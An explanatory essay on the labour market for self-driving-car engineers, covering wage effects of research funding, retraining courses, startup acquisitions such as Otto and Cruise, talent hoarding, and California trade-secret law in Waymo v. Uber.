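If Uber doubles its budget for experts, it can double its staff by hiring from Google and the universities, and it may conclude that higher spending produces more engineers. But not every firm can do this at once. Romer (2001), in *Should the Government Subsidize Supply or Demand in the Market for Scientists*, made this argument about government support for research, starting with the extreme case in which the number of scientists and engineers is fixed. A tax credit or grant then leads firms to bid against each other for the same people, and the whole subsidy goes to higher wages, with no additional research.

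Romer was criticising public subsidies, but the same arithmetic applies to money from Google's advertising or Uber's investors. His model treats all experts as interchangeable and leaves out computers, sensors and test cars, which firms can buy more of. Romer justified leaving out equipment by arguing that salaries make up most research spending. That is less obviously true of a project that runs a fleet of cars, but extra cars still need people who know what to test.

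### Evidence from scientists' wages

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, tested whether more research money raises scientists' pay. He compared changes in federal research spending with wages in the Current Population Survey, a large American household survey. Military spending is useful here because it rises and falls for political reasons, so it is less likely that high wages caused the spending or that a technology boom caused both.

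During the defence build-up of 1980 to 1984, federal research spending grew by 11% as a share of the economy. According to Romer's summary of Goolsbee's estimates, this raised physicists' wages by 6.2% and aeronautical engineers' by 5%. *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (Postrel, 1999) reports from the full study, which covered 1968 to 1994, that mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers also gained, while mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work, did not. If engineers' pay had been rising in general, the second group should have gained too.

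Goolsbee concluded that the usual estimates of the effect of research subsidies may be 30 to 50% too high, because they count higher wages as more research. Subsidies also raise costs for employers who don't receive them. When military contracts raise the pay of electrical engineers, a computer manufacturer has to pay its own engineers more and can afford less research. NREC was in much the same position after Uber's offers in 2015.

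Later research is more encouraging about whether money can produce more researchers. Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen, whose findings appear in The National Interest's *Note to Trump*, studied industries across the OECD countries and firms in France. They used predicted changes in defence research to isolate the effect of government money. A 10% increase in government-funded research led to 4.3% more privately funded research. Their analysis of wages and jobs suggested that firms employed more researchers and did not just pay existing ones more.

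These results don't necessarily contradict Goolsbee's. A pharmaceutical or electronics industry that wants more researchers can hire from a large number of graduates and from neighbouring industries. Firms that wanted self-driving veterans in 2015 had no similar supply, and higher salaries could not produce more veterans within months. Goolsbee's result is probably the better guide to the market for veterans, and the work of Moretti and his colleagues to the market for the people who worked alongside them.

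### How quickly newcomers could learn

Self-driving teams grew much faster than an elasticity of 0.2 would allow. Google and NREC together had about 320 people in 2015 and 2016, while Uber's unit alone had 1,000 by 2019. With an elasticity of 0.2, tripling the number of staff would require pay to rise by a factor of 3^5, or 243, which would raise a salary of $138,000 to about $33 million. Pay did not rise nearly that much, so the supply of staff in general must have been far more elastic than the supply of veterans.

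Many of the additional people were probably software engineers from other industries. Udacity's course was an attempt to retrain such engineers in large numbers. It cost $2,400 for three 12-week terms, and Mercedes-Benz, the chipmaker Nvidia and Otto helped write the curriculum. Students learned to write code for a self-driving Lincoln sedan. By late September 2016, more than 11,000 people, many of them already working in software, had applied for 250 places. Udacity then enlarged the intake, and Fortune (2016) reported a first group of 500 students, with groups of 1,500 and 2,500 to follow.

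Romer thought students responded weakly to demand partly because nobody told them what scientists earned. His assistant had asked 60 leading graduate programmes in science and engineering for information, and none sent figures on its graduates' salaries, while seven of ten business schools included them without a special request. The number of applications is good evidence that this worry did not apply to self-driving engineering. In 2016, students could learn from newspapers that these engineers were in demand, because Thrun's $10 million figure was widely printed.

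Fewer people finished such courses and found jobs than signed up for them. In 2017 Class Central counted 10,000 students on Udacity's self-driving course, of whom 60 had found work in the field before anyone graduated. The first graduating class had more than 400 people, according to Udacity. By May 2019 over 21,000 had signed up, and Mercedes-Benz had hired more than 40 of the graduates (Xconomy's *Sebastian Thrun and Udacity Launch New Self-Driving Nanodegree* (2019)). Uber took about as many people from NREC, but they had much more experience.

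Udacity did not publish a completion rate for this course, but the average across all its programmes of this type was 34%. At that rate, 21,000 enrolments would eventually produce about 7,000 graduates, many times the number of veterans in 2015. The total could be higher, because the first group seems to have done much better than 34%. But some students will have taken the course out of interest, with no plan to change jobs.

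Employers did not treat the graduates as replacements for veterans. When Udacity announced the course, Google's X division required robotics engineers to have a master's degree or equivalent practical experience, plus hands-on expertise in areas such as computer vision or laser sensing (Fortune (2016)). A nine-month course could teach a programmer to detect lane markings and combine readings from several sensors, but it couldn't provide the experience of finding out, after a year of testing, that a promising method fails in heavy rain. Thrun's graduates could do useful work under someone with that experience, which if anything made the veterans more valuable.

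Universities were slower to respond, since Romer put a doctorate at four to eight years after the first degree. A student who started one in 2015 because of the headlines would have finished between 2019 and 2023. Romer also doubted that American universities expanded scientific training much when demand rose. Science departments had little incentive to take more students, and grading in mathematics was harsh. In the courses he examined, 54% of mathematics students got an A or B, compared with 85% of English students.

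Immigration responded more to higher pay than the supply of American experts did. Between 1986 and 1995, the number of science and engineering doctorates that American universities awarded to noncitizens doubled from about 4,500 to 9,000, while the number awarded to citizens grew from about 8,000 to 10,000. These figures are too old to be strong evidence about 2015, but they suggest that additional experts were likely to come from abroad. Udacity also hoped to reach people abroad who could not attend the leading American universities.

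High pay in 2015 may therefore have increased the supply of engineers more in 2020 than in 2016. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues include this delay in the fuller version of their model, where high wages draw more researchers into a field later. They also recommend affordable online courses to make switching fields easier. That seems right for the retrained programmers, but firms that needed experts quickly still had to compete for people who had been learning the work since the DARPA contests.

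### Whether high pay moved experts to better uses

Even if the number of experts were fixed, higher pay could still help by moving them to where they were most useful. An engineer improving a robotic mower at NREC might contribute more by working on a self-driving car, and a firm with good plans and plenty of test cars should be able to outbid one without them.

Lehr (2025) gives another reason to welcome the competition. A large employer with few rivals for its inventors can keep their pay down by hiring fewer of them, because each additional hire would force it to raise pay more widely. It then does less research. Competitors who make generous offers weaken the employer's power to hold down pay, and could increase both pay and total employment in research.

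However, offers also reflect benefits to the firm that are of no use to the public, such as slowing a rival down. Suppose that an engineer would add $2 million to the value of Google's project and $1 million to Uber's, but that her departure would also protect $3 million of Uber's business by slowing Google down. Uber could then offer up to $4 million and outbid Google, even though her work would be worth more at Google. Travis Kalanick had reason to pay a great deal to slow a rival down because he thought second place would be fatal, whether or not that explains any particular hire.

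Akcigit and Goldschlag (2023), in *Where Have All the "Creative Talents" Gone?*, model an established firm that hires an inventor and then does nothing with her idea. In an example with invented numbers, the firm earns 10 from its old product. A startup employs an inventor whose idea would replace that product and earn 12, but costs 5 to develop. The startup would make 7. The established firm would gain only 2 by developing the idea itself, which isn't worth the cost, but it loses all 10 if the startup succeeds. So it can outbid the startup for the inventor and leave her idea unused.

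A study of the careers of about 760,000 American inventors between 2000 and 2016 compared those hired by established firms (at least 21 years old, with at least 1,000 employees) with those hired by firms no more than five years old. It matched each pair on age, sector, date of hire and either patenting or earnings over the previous four years. After the move, inventors at the established firms earned 12.6% more than their matches at young firms. They also applied for about 6% fewer patents, relative to their earlier average, and their patents received about 12% fewer citations.

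Akcigit and Goldschlag do not present these as causal estimates. Another possible explanation is that inventors who want a quieter life choose large companies, while those with promising ideas accept lower pay at startups. Even inventors with identical patent records can differ in this way. Patents are also an uncertain measure of progress in self-driving software, because firms keep much of it secret.

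The comparison with the self-driving competition is loose in any case. Google was 17 years old in 2015, so it would not have counted as an established firm, and Uber, founded in 2009, was slightly too old to count as a young one. Apple, GM, Ford and Toyota would all have counted as established. There is also little sign that anyone hired experts to shelve their ideas. Google had no taxi business to protect, Uber wanted to stop paying drivers, and both spent heavily on building cars.

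Firms can obstruct competitors through hiring, even if they shelve nothing. In the model of Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues, established firms hire more researchers than they otherwise would, partly to raise the wages that potential competitors have to pay. Across American industries, they find that more research spending by established firms goes with fewer new firms in the same industry, particularly where researchers are scarce. This suggests that the bidding of 2015 and 2016 should have discouraged startups, but by late 2017 more than 40 companies were licensed to test self-driving cars in California. Investors had a reason to fund startups despite the salaries, because a small team of experts might sell for hundreds of millions of dollars.

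## Buying a startup for its engineers

Uber hired NREC's engineers directly. A year later, it bought Anthony Levandowski's company to get him and the people around him. Silicon Valley calls a purchase made mainly for the staff an acquihire. In 2016 and 2017, GM, Uber and the car-parts maker Delphi each bought a self-driving startup, for a reported total of more than $2 billion. They paid far less than that when the deals closed, because most of Uber's price and much of GM's depended on what the engineers did after the sale.

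### How an acquihire pays people

A startup's shareholders usually receive part of the price in cash or stock at closing. The buyer may put another part in escrow, where a third party holds it for a while in case of problems. Employees often get shares in the buyer that vest, or become theirs, in instalments as they stay. If a buyer promises an engineer 40,000 shares over four years and she leaves after one, she keeps about 10,000 and loses the rest. The buyer may also promise earn-outs, extra payments if the team reaches agreed milestones.

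Vesting shares and earn-outs pay engineers for future work, unlike Google's Chauffeur bonuses. Earn-outs also shift much of the risk of failure from the buyer to the team.

A buyer could instead recruit the startup's engineers one by one and pay its shareholders nothing. *Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2023) lists several explanations for why buyers often don't. Coyle and Polsky think that reputation matters, while Selby and Mayer stress that a purchase brings the entire team. Bar-Isaac, Johnson and Nocke argue that buying the startup removes the employer most likely to compete for those workers, which keeps their pay down. The team explanation looks strongest for self-driving cars, because NREC's projects suffered when they lost most of their members. A purchase usually also brings the startup's code and test vehicles.

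### The price of Otto

Levandowski left Google on 27 January 2016, nearly two weeks after he and Lior Ron officially launched Otto, according to the court-approved timeline in Fortune's *Waymo v. Uber* (2018). Otto and Uber signed a term sheet, an outline of the deal, in February, and Uber announced the purchase in August. Cameron Poetzscher, who ran corporate development at Uber, testified that in late 2015 Uber had expected to be Otto's customer, but then decided "we'd rather have these people as employees".

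Ron said the price, including earn-outs, was 1% of Uber's latest valuation, or about $680 million. In return, Uber got 90 engineers and a founder-financed company that was less than a year old and was testing six trucks. Otto's employees would also share 20% of the profits from the trucking business (Fortune's *Uber’s $680 Million Gut-Punch to Google*).

Poetzscher's testimony, which came out during Waymo's lawsuit, made the deal look quite different. He described $100,000 in cash and about 12 million Uber shares, contingent on milestones. IEEE Spectrum's *By Firing Anthony Levandowski, Uber Got Otto on the Cheap* worked out that the shares were 0.8% of the company, worth about $566 million at Uber's 2016 valuation. The article took the $100,000 to be a payment to each employee, which would add about $9 million. (That is doubtful. Ron later testified that he had made only $20,000 from the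 deal.)

Uber awarded Levandowski about 5.3 million shares, 44% of the total. At about $47 a share, the price implied by the $566 million figure, they were worth $250 million, which matches the value Waymo's lawyers gave in court, as reported in Reuters' *Former Waymo Engineer Got $250 Million in Uber Stock After Leaving Alphabet* (2017). But Uber fired him in May 2017, before any of the shares had vested, so the report that he received over $250 million and the report that he left with almost nothing can both be right.

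Waymo's lawyers also pointed out that the vesting period began the day after he left Google, which they took as evidence that he was already working for Uber. Uber replied that it had made the award in August and backdated the start so that his months at Otto would count. By May 2017 about 16 months of the period had passed, so some of his shares might have vested if time had been the only condition. None had, and the milestones are the more likely reason.

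After he left, about 6.7 million shares remained for everyone else. A proposed investment by the Japanese firm SoftBank valued them at $33 each, or $221 million in all, which IEEE Spectrum took as a rough lower figure for the final price. The price could have been even lower, because Bratic (2017), in *Rebuttal Expert Report of Walter Bratic*, cited testimony from April and August 2017 that the team had reached no milestones. Bratic was an accountant working for Uber's side, which benefited from making Otto look worthless, but Ron's $20,000 also suggests a low price.

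Uber never published a final total. Levandowski later claimed that it had also failed to honour an agreement with Otto Trucking, a sister company that held the rights to the profit share. The two sides reached a confidential settlement, which a bankruptcy court approved in May 2022 (Uber's *Google v. Levandowski & Ron; Google v. Levandowski*). On the available evidence, Otto's people received between very little and about a third of the reported $680 million. Uber also gave Waymo 0.34% of its stock to settle the lawsuit, according to The Register's *Uber and its 245 million reasons to settle with Google's Waymo* (2018). That is about three-quarters of the 0.45% it had set aside for Otto's remaining staff.

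### Cruise, nuTonomy and Argo AI

There are two figures for what GM paid for Cruise. In March 2016 reporters put the price at just over $1 billion, but in July GM's finance chief, Chuck Stevens, said the company had paid $581 million, about half in cash and half in new shares. Primack (2016) went back to his sources for *More on What GM Paid To Buy Cruise Automation*, and they repeated the $1 billion figure, one of them after checking the deal documents. GM's figure left out cash in escrow, retention packages and awards for technical and commercial milestones. A spokesman said GM regarded anything above $581 million as employment costs. So more than $400 million, roughly two-fifths of the reported price, had not yet gone to anyone, and much of it would go only to people who stayed or met the milestones.

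Delphi agreed in October 2017 to buy nuTonomy, a Boston startup, for $400 million upfront and about $50 million in earn-outs. NuTonomy had just over 100 employees, including 70 engineers and scientists (Delphi, *Acquisition brings together industry-leading autonomous driving solutions providers*). The earn-outs covered three years (Associated Press, *Delphi acquires self-driving startup nuTonomy for $450m*, 2017). Only 11% of the total price depended on results. NuTonomy already had partnerships with Lyft and the French carmaker PSA, which may have put it in a stronger negotiating position than Otto. Delphi soon split in two, and nuTonomy went to the half called Aptiv.

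Ford (2017) described its $1 billion for Argo AI as an investment over five years in return for a majority stake, though journalists often list it alongside these deals. The money would pay for developing self-driving software rather than for buying an existing team. Argo expected to have more than 200 staff by the end of the first year, some of them from Ford's own self-driving group. Its founders, Bryan Salesky from Google and Peter Rander from Uber, had both worked at NREC earlier. Employees received a significant share of Argo's equity, so an engineer there could hope for a payout like those at Cruise without leaving for another startup. Ford could not easily have offered that inside a century-old car company.

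### Prices per engineer

| Deal | Amount | People | Amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otto, as reported | $680 million | 90 | $7.6 million |
| Otto, value of the shares in Poetzscher's testimony | $566 million | 90 | $6.3 million |
| Otto, shares left after Levandowski's dismissal | $221 million | 89 | $2.5 million |
| Cruise, as reported | $1 billion | about 30 | $33 million |
| Cruise, paid at closing | $581 million | about 30 | $19 million |
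| nuTonomy, with earn-outs | $450 million | 70 engineers | $6.4 million |
| Argo AI, investment over five years | $1 billion | 200 (planned) | $5 million |

Sebastian Thrun's figure of $10 million per person looks high for Otto and nuTonomy and far too low for Cruise. He counted 70 employees at Otto, but later reports counted 90. The Argo figure comes to $1 million per person per year and has to cover test cars and offices as well as pay, so it is closer to an operating budget than a purchase price.

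These amounts, like Thrun's, are not what a typical engineer received. Without Levandowski and his shares, the average at Otto drops from $6.3 million to $3.5 million, and Ron presumably received a large part of the remaining total. Even so, the amounts are far above ordinary pay. Hawkins quoted an average of $295,000 a year, including bonuses and equity, for top self-driving engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area in *The Waymo v. Uber trial has shaken my confidence in self-driving cars*. At that rate, $7.6 million would pay one engineer for about 26 years.

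The averages also leave out the value of technology. Uber's side bought Tyto, a lidar company with five employees, for $8 million in cash plus 2.75% of Otto's equity. Waymo's damages expert attributed the whole $8 million to one trade secret, and Judge William Alsup called this absurd because the money had also bought employees, legitimate intellectual property and equipment (US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc. et al* (2017)). Dividing the whole price by the number of engineers makes the same error by attributing all of it to the engineers. The error is probably largest for Cruise, since it's hard to believe that GM valued each of 30 engineers at four or five times what Uber and Delphi were paying.

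### What Uber expected to gain

In January 2016 Nina Qi, a corporate development manager at Uber, tried to calculate what Otto might be worth to the company. John Bares, who ran Uber's Pittsburgh unit, and his colleague Brian McClendon had told her that the purchase would speed up the self-driving programme, but they didn't know how to quantify this. They later guessed that it would save 12 to 24 months. Qi took an internal model of Uber's future driverless business and shifted its timeline one or two years earlier.

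| Coverage by 2022 | One year gained | Two years gained |
|---|---|---|
| 13 cities | $836 million | $1.69 billion |
| 30 cities | $1.585 billion | $2.61 billion |

Transport Topics reported that Waymo's lawyer gave the range as $830 million to $4 billion at the 2018 trial. The $4 billion figure may come from another version of the analysis, since Alsup's summary of Qi's slide goes no higher than $2.61 billion.

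Qi estimated what saving a year would be worth, and she testified that her numbers were never meant to prove that Otto would save one. She also said that nobody reviewed the slide and that Uber did not use it to set the price. She had an obvious reason to play it down, as Waymo wanted to base its damages claim on it. But there is some reason to doubt the numbers, because a comparison in the same set of slides valued Google's entire self-driving project at $2.1 billion, less than Qi's highest estimate for getting a much weaker programme to market two years sooner.

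Meeting notes from Uber recorded Travis Kalanick as thinking that contact with Levandowski's team would save a year, Jeong reported from the trial in *Uber is just too underhanded to play the underdog against Waymo*. After meeting Levandowski that January, Bares wrote that a day with him could save Uber months, and that each month was worth $20 million, the amount Bares's unit was then spending per month. On that measure alone, Otto would have had to save Uber 34 months to justify $680 million, so the case for the purchase depended on future profits, not lower development costs.

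Bares testified that his optimism lasted three or four weeks. By the time the deal closed in August 2016, he expected a setback. He complained that Otto had brought no usable lasers, that the trucks were a distraction and that Levandowski's attempts to manage the Pittsburgh staff had disrupted their work. Bares may have been biased, since he was an Uber employee testifying in Uber's defence and had lost control of the programme to Levandowski. But his complaints are specific enough to take seriously, and the gap between Qi's forecast of 295,000 driverless trips in 2017 and the actual total of zero supports him.

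### What a year is worth

Was $680 million a foolish price for the chance of gaining a year? Let V be the value today of a driverless business that starts on the earlier date, and r the annual discount rate, which measures how much less a dollar is worth if it arrives a year later. If everything happens a year later, the business is worth V/(1+r) today. The gain from the extra year is therefore

V − V/(1+r) = V(1 − 1/(1+r)).

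At r = 10%, this is about 9.1% of V. Gaining one year with certainty is therefore worth $680 million if V is about $7.5 billion, or 11% of Uber's $68 billion valuation at the time. This must have looked cheap to Kalanick, who feared that second place would be fatal.

The purchase was not certain to save Uber a year, however. If it saves a year with probability p and otherwise saves nothing, Uber's expected gain is p × V(1 − 1/(1+r)), so the business has to be worth more to justify the same price.

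| Probability of gaining a year | V needed at r = 10% | V needed at r = 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $7.5 billion | $5.2 billion |
| 50% | $15 billion | $10.4 billion |
| 25% | $30 billion | $21 billion |
| 10% | $75 billion | $52 billion |

(The requirement falls at 15% because delay costs more when the discount rate is higher. But V itself also shrinks at a higher rate, so this doesn't make the purchase any more attractive.)

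This table applies to a buyer who pays the full price whatever happens, but Uber had promised most of the price only if the team reached its milestones. If reaching them meant gaining the year, Uber's expected payment would also be multiplied by p. The p would then cancel out, and the purchase would be worthwhile whenever V exceeded $7.5 billion, even with a 10% chance of success. In practice, a team could reach its milestones without saving Uber a year, and Uber had to bear salaries, disruption and a lawsuit regardless. Still, the structure of the deal made it much more sensible than its headline price suggested.

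A driverless business could be that large. Waymo was seeking a valuation of nearly $110 billion in early 2026. Discounted back ten years at 10%, that comes to about $42 billion, which is $3.9 billion more than if the same valuation had come a year later. This overstates what Uber could have expected in 2016, because Waymo is the most successful company in the field and the calculation ignores the billions that investors had to put in.

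The weaker assumption is that one team could bring the whole project forward by a year. Uber's engineers worked on many parts of the car at the same time. The hardware department had 155 people and the software department 405, according to Bratic, and both kept working while the lidar was being improved. If the software needs four more years and the lidar two, finishing the lidar a year early does not bring the launch forward. Levandowski himself told Larry Page in January 2016 that Google's project needed "better software", so a team valued partly for its lasers may not have been working on what was holding Uber back.

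### Whether acquired engineers stay

A company that buys a startup keeps its staff only as long as they want to stay. In *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, Kim (2024) compared people who joined American firms through the purchase of a startup with ordinary new hires. New hires are the right comparison because people in new jobs are more likely to leave than long-standing employees. According to Recruiting News Network's *The challenge of retaining startup talent after an acquisition*, Kim used census records from 1990 to 2011, covering 3,700 acquisitions, 230,000 acquired workers and 1.6 million regular hires.

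The acquired workers left at significantly higher rates. In an earlier version of the research, 33% left within a year, compared with 12% of regular hires with similar skills and experience (Somers, in *Your acquired hires are leaving. Here’s why*). At those rates, a company like Otto would lose about 30 of its 90 people in the first year, compared with 11 of 90 regular hires. Ng and Stuart (2021), in *Acquired employees versus hired employees*, matched acquired staff with people the same firms had hired directly in the same year and also found that acquired staff were more likely to leave.

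One plausible reason is that an ordinary recruit and her new employer chose each other, whereas an engineer who joined a startup of 30 people may find herself working for GM without ever having applied there. Some of those who leave start their own companies. In *Startup Acquisitions, Relocation, and Employee Entrepreneurship* (2020), Kim found that being acquired substantially raised the rate at which workers became founders, perhaps because the new owner had little interest in their ideas.

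*Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy* found a smaller gap in turnover between acquired workers and regular hires when the workers had been at the startup longer, when its founders stayed and when the buyer kept it as a separate unit. Otto did badly on all three. Its staff had been there for months at most, and Anthony Levandowski, its best-known founder, lasted nine months at Uber. His co-founder Lior Ron had promised that Otto would remain independent, but Uber put Levandowski in charge of its whole self-driving programme on the day it announced the deal. IEEE Spectrum reported that by late 2017 another co-founder, Claire Delaunay, was at the chipmaker Nvidia, and other engineers had gone to Zoox, Starsky, Argo and Scoot. nuTonomy and Argo had better prospects of keeping their engineers by these criteria, because nuTonomy kept its base in Boston and Ford gave Argo substantial independence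 and left its founders in charge.

Kim's data end before the self-driving deals and cover many kinds of startups, most of which probably did not offer hundreds of millions of dollars to employees who stayed. Such awards should reduce departures, but they may have had little effect at Otto, because shares tied to milestones give engineers little reason to stay once they no longer expect to reach those milestones.

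### Buying talent to keep it from rivals

A firm may buy a startup partly to hold back a rival, just as it may outbid that rival for a single engineer. Benkert and colleagues call this talent hoarding, which they define as employing people who could be more productive elsewhere. In their model, two firms compete in one market and a startup operates in another, so neither firm has to fear the startup as a future competitor. Each firm may be a good or a poor match for the startup's staff. One firm discovers the startup first and can make an offer before the other knows about it.

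A well-matched firm always buys. A poorly matched firm loses money on the purchase itself, but it also has to consider what happens if it holds back. It buys when

probability that the rival is a good match ≥ loss on the purchase ÷ damage from a well-matched rival getting the team.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the startup costs 10 and would raise the poorly matched firm's profit from 100 to 106. The firm would lose 4 on the deal. If a well-matched rival bought the startup instead, the firm's profit would fall by 20, from 100 to 80. The firm should therefore buy the startup whenever the chance that such a rival would otherwise buy it is at least 4/20, or 20%, even though the engineers would have been more useful where they were.

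The problem is worse with people than with technology. A firm that buys a patent it can't use well can license it to the rival and share the gain, but it doesn't own its engineers and can't sell them to the rival. The best it can do is keep them from leaving.

In the model, hoarding is most likely when there are few buyers, when they find the startup one after another and when the startup has little bargaining power. A dominant firm has more reason to hoard than a challenger, since it has more to lose. If all the buyers bid at once, hoarding becomes less common, and with enough competitors it disappears. Adding a third firm to the original two can make hoarding more common, though, because it also raises the chance that one of the firms is a good match.

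Otto meets few of these conditions. It was negotiating with Lyft and Google while it talked to Uber, and Levandowski texted Ron that he was "super pumped" about a deal with Page, so its founders could play the buyers off against each other. Uber was behind Google in the technology and far from dominant. It also put Levandowski in charge of its entire programme, which would be odd if it had hired him mainly to keep him from a competitor. Otto turned out to be a poor match for Uber, but hoarding requires the buyer to know that beforehand, and Kalanick clearly expected a good match. Bares saw the problems by the time the deal closed, but Uber had committed to the deal's outline six months earlier.

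Some evidence suggests that Uber also valued the harm to Google. Alsup's order lists the chance to disrupt and slow down competitors among the legitimate benefits Uber anticipated from the purchase. Kalanick testified that Page was "super unpumped" about it. Benkert and colleagues' argument doesn't require denial to be the only motive, but it is unknown how much of Otto's price reflected that motive.

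The other purchases offer less support. Delphi let nuTonomy keep working with Lyft and PSA, which it would be unlikely to do if it wanted to keep nuTonomy's expertise from others. GM's purchase of Cruise is harder to judge, because GM had no comparable team and could have wanted the engineers for that reason alone. Ford's stake in Argo resembles an extension of the model in which a firm buys part of a startup and gains the power to block its sale to a competitor. Benkert and colleagues find that such stakes waste less talent than full purchases but occur more often. As majority owner, Ford could presumably have stopped a rival from buying Argo. It planned to let Argo license its software to other companies, but in the model a firm will readily license technology while hoarding the people who made it.

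## What a departing engineer may take: contracts, trade secrets and Waymo v. Uber

Whether a firm recruited engineers one by one or bought their startup, it wanted knowledge that an earlier employer had paid for. That employer could try to stop the engineers from leaving or from using what they had learned. Google, Uber, Apple and Tesla all had their headquarters in California, where the law almost never lets an employer stop engineers from leaving. Google's attempt to stop the use of what its former engineers had learned led to Waymo v. Uber, the best-known lawsuit in the field.

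### Non-compete clauses and no-poach agreements

A non-compete clause bars a departing employee from working for a competitor for some time, often a year or two. Courts in most American states enforce these clauses if they seem reasonable in length and scope. California has refused to since 1872. Section 16600 of its Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains someone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business. In 2008 the state's supreme court confirmed, in *Edwards v. Arthur Andersen*, that employers could not avoid this rule by writing the clause narrowly. So Google could not use such a clause to keep Anthony Levandowski out of the industry for a year after he resigned.

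The law makes an exception for people who sell a business. An owner who sells her whole stake in a company can make a binding promise to the buyer not to compete with it, although courts are suspicious when the seller is really an employee with token shares. This gave firms another reason to buy a startup instead of recruiting its founders.

In the mid-2000s several Californian technology companies tried to keep their staff by agreeing not to approach one another's employees. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin wrote in a 2005 email that Steve Jobs of Apple had telephoned him and threatened "war" if Google hired from Apple's browser team. In September 2010 the US Justice Department sued Google, Apple, Adobe, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over these no-poach agreements, and the companies settled at once by promising to end them. Employees then brought their own lawsuit on behalf of about 64,000 people.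 Google, Apple, Intel and Adobe settled it in 2015 for $415 million, roughly $6,500 per person before lawyers' fees.

The bidding for self-driving engineers began a few years after the Justice Department's case against no-poach agreements. If the agreements had survived, Apple would have found it harder to recruit from Google, and pay might have risen more slowly. But Uber was not one of the companies the department sued, so the agreements would probably not have protected Google from the competitor it worried about most.

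### Skills, memory and files

Without non-compete clauses, a California employer has to rely mainly on trade-secret law. Information counts as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't generally know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A competitor breaks the law if it acquires the secret by improper means such as theft, or if it uses the secret when it knows or has reason to know that someone obtained it that way. A competitor may legally work out the same thing independently or take apart a product to see how it works.

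This leaves an engineer free to use her skills at her next job. If she has spent five years designing lidar, she can use what she knows about how lenses bend light, which suppliers are reliable and how to find a fault in a circuit board. But the exact laser spacing that her old employer chose after months of testing may be a trade secret, even if she takes it only in her memory.

Trade secret law, however, is hard to enforce against what an engineer remembers. Courts in some states will bar an employee from a similar job on the theory that she could not avoid using what she knows. A California appeals court rejected this theory in 2002, in *Whyte v. Schlage Lock*, because it would amount to a non-compete clause that the employee had never signed. In California, the old employer therefore has to show that she has misused a secret or threatens to. Self-driving veterans were valuable for knowing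 things like which promising methods had failed. An old employer can rarely prove misuse of that knowledge, because the new employer will simply not try those methods.

Copied files are much easier to trace than remembered knowledge. Servers record who downloaded what, and a former employee who has 14,000 documents cannot plausibly claim to have reproduced them from memory.

### The 14,000 files

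Waymo sued Uber in February 2017 and asked for an order restricting Uber's lidar work until the trial. *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc* (Alsup, 2017), the ruling on that request in May, sets out the evidence in detail. Alsup was deciding quickly on an incomplete record, so his findings are about what Waymo would probably prove, but Uber did not dispute most of the chronology.

In the summer of 2015, Levandowski told his colleague Pierre Droz that he had talked with Brian McClendon, an executive on Uber's self-driving project. He said Uber would be interested in buying the team behind Google's lidar.

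| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 3 December 2015 | Levandowski searches Google's intranet for how to log in to the project's protected design server. |
| 11 December | He installs the necessary software and downloads more than 14,000 files (9.7 gigabytes, of which 2 concern lidar). |
| 14 December | He connects a portable storage device to the laptop for about eight hours. |
| 18 December | He wipes the laptop by installing a new operating system. |
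| 4 and 11 January 2016 | He exports six more documents to a personal device. |
| 5 January | He tells Droz that he plans to "replicate" Google's lidar at his new company. |
| 12–13 January | Uber executives exchange emails about a list of milestones for his "NewCo". |
| 15 January | He forms the company that becomes Otto. |
| 27 January | He resigns without notice. |
| By 29 January | Uber and Levandowski are sharing legal communications in anticipation of a lawsuit. |

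In March, Uber had the forensic firm Stroz Friedberg examine Levandowski's files and devices. On 11 April, Uber signed the merger agreements for Otto and its sister company, along with a separate agreement to indemnify Levandowski against certain claims, according to the *Settlement Agreement* (2022) that ended the dispute.

Waymo found its evidence partly by luck. A Google security engineer discovered the downloads around October 2016, after a run of resignations made managers suspicious. In December a circuit-board supplier accidentally copied a Waymo employee on an email with drawings of a board for Uber, and Waymo thought the design looked like its own. Two months later, a public records request in Nevada turned up a document in which Otto described a custom-built lidar with 64 lasers.

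### What the judge found likely

Alsup found "compelling evidence" that Levandowski had taken the files. He also found that Uber knew, or should have known, that Levandowski had them when it bought his company. Levandowski refused to answer most questions, invoking his constitutional right against self-incrimination, and Uber did not deny that he had taken the files.

It was harder to establish whether Uber had used the files. Uber had searched its servers and found none of the 14,000. Alsup thought this proved little, because Levandowski could have consulted them on his own laptop at any time and passed on what he read as his own ideas. He noticed that Uber's account of how it developed its lidar almost entirely omitted Levandowski, although Uber had agreed to a deal worth hundreds of millions of dollars and put him in charge of the whole programme.

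Two design details made Alsup suspect that information had reached Uber. The first was the position of laser diodes on a circuit board. Waymo could not own the choice between letting a diode stick out over the edge, stop short of it or lie flush with it, because engineers generally know the advantages of each. But Fuji, Uber's lidar at the time, matched a specific feature that Waymo said it had reached after months of trial and error. Asked about the match, an Uber engineer testified that the value had been "easy to type", and Alsup did not believe him. The second detail was an arrangement of boards and diodes that Alsup had seen only in Waymo's and Uber's lidars.

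He concluded that there were "serious questions" about whether Uber had misused secrets, a lower standard than finding that Waymo would probably win. The two matches don't show how the information reached Uber, since engineers who had worked on Waymo's lidar might have remembered both features. That would not necessarily have been an excuse, though it would have been much less dramatic than using a stolen archive.

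Uber had taken more care with other recruits. Sameer Kshirsagar, a former Waymo manager, had exported five documents shortly before he left for Otto. He swore that he had needed them for his job and had kept no copies. His offer letters from Otto and Uber told him not to bring confidential information. Uber produced no such letter for Levandowski and could not find any policy limiting what he contributed to its lidar.

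### The claims he rejected

Waymo had listed 121 trade secrets, and Alsup thought it was trying to claim far too much. Every lidar company has to balance the same considerations, such as range and cost. A company's specific solution may be secret, he wrote, but that should not let it own a whole family of alternatives.

Alsup's main example was the first secret on the list, which covered the spacing of light sources on a circuit board in very general terms. Objects look smaller through a lens as they get farther away, so lasers aimed at distant points must sit closer together behind the lens to cover the road evenly. Alsup called this "Optics 101". General principles like these belong to the "intellectual equipment" of technical employees, who can take them to any job.

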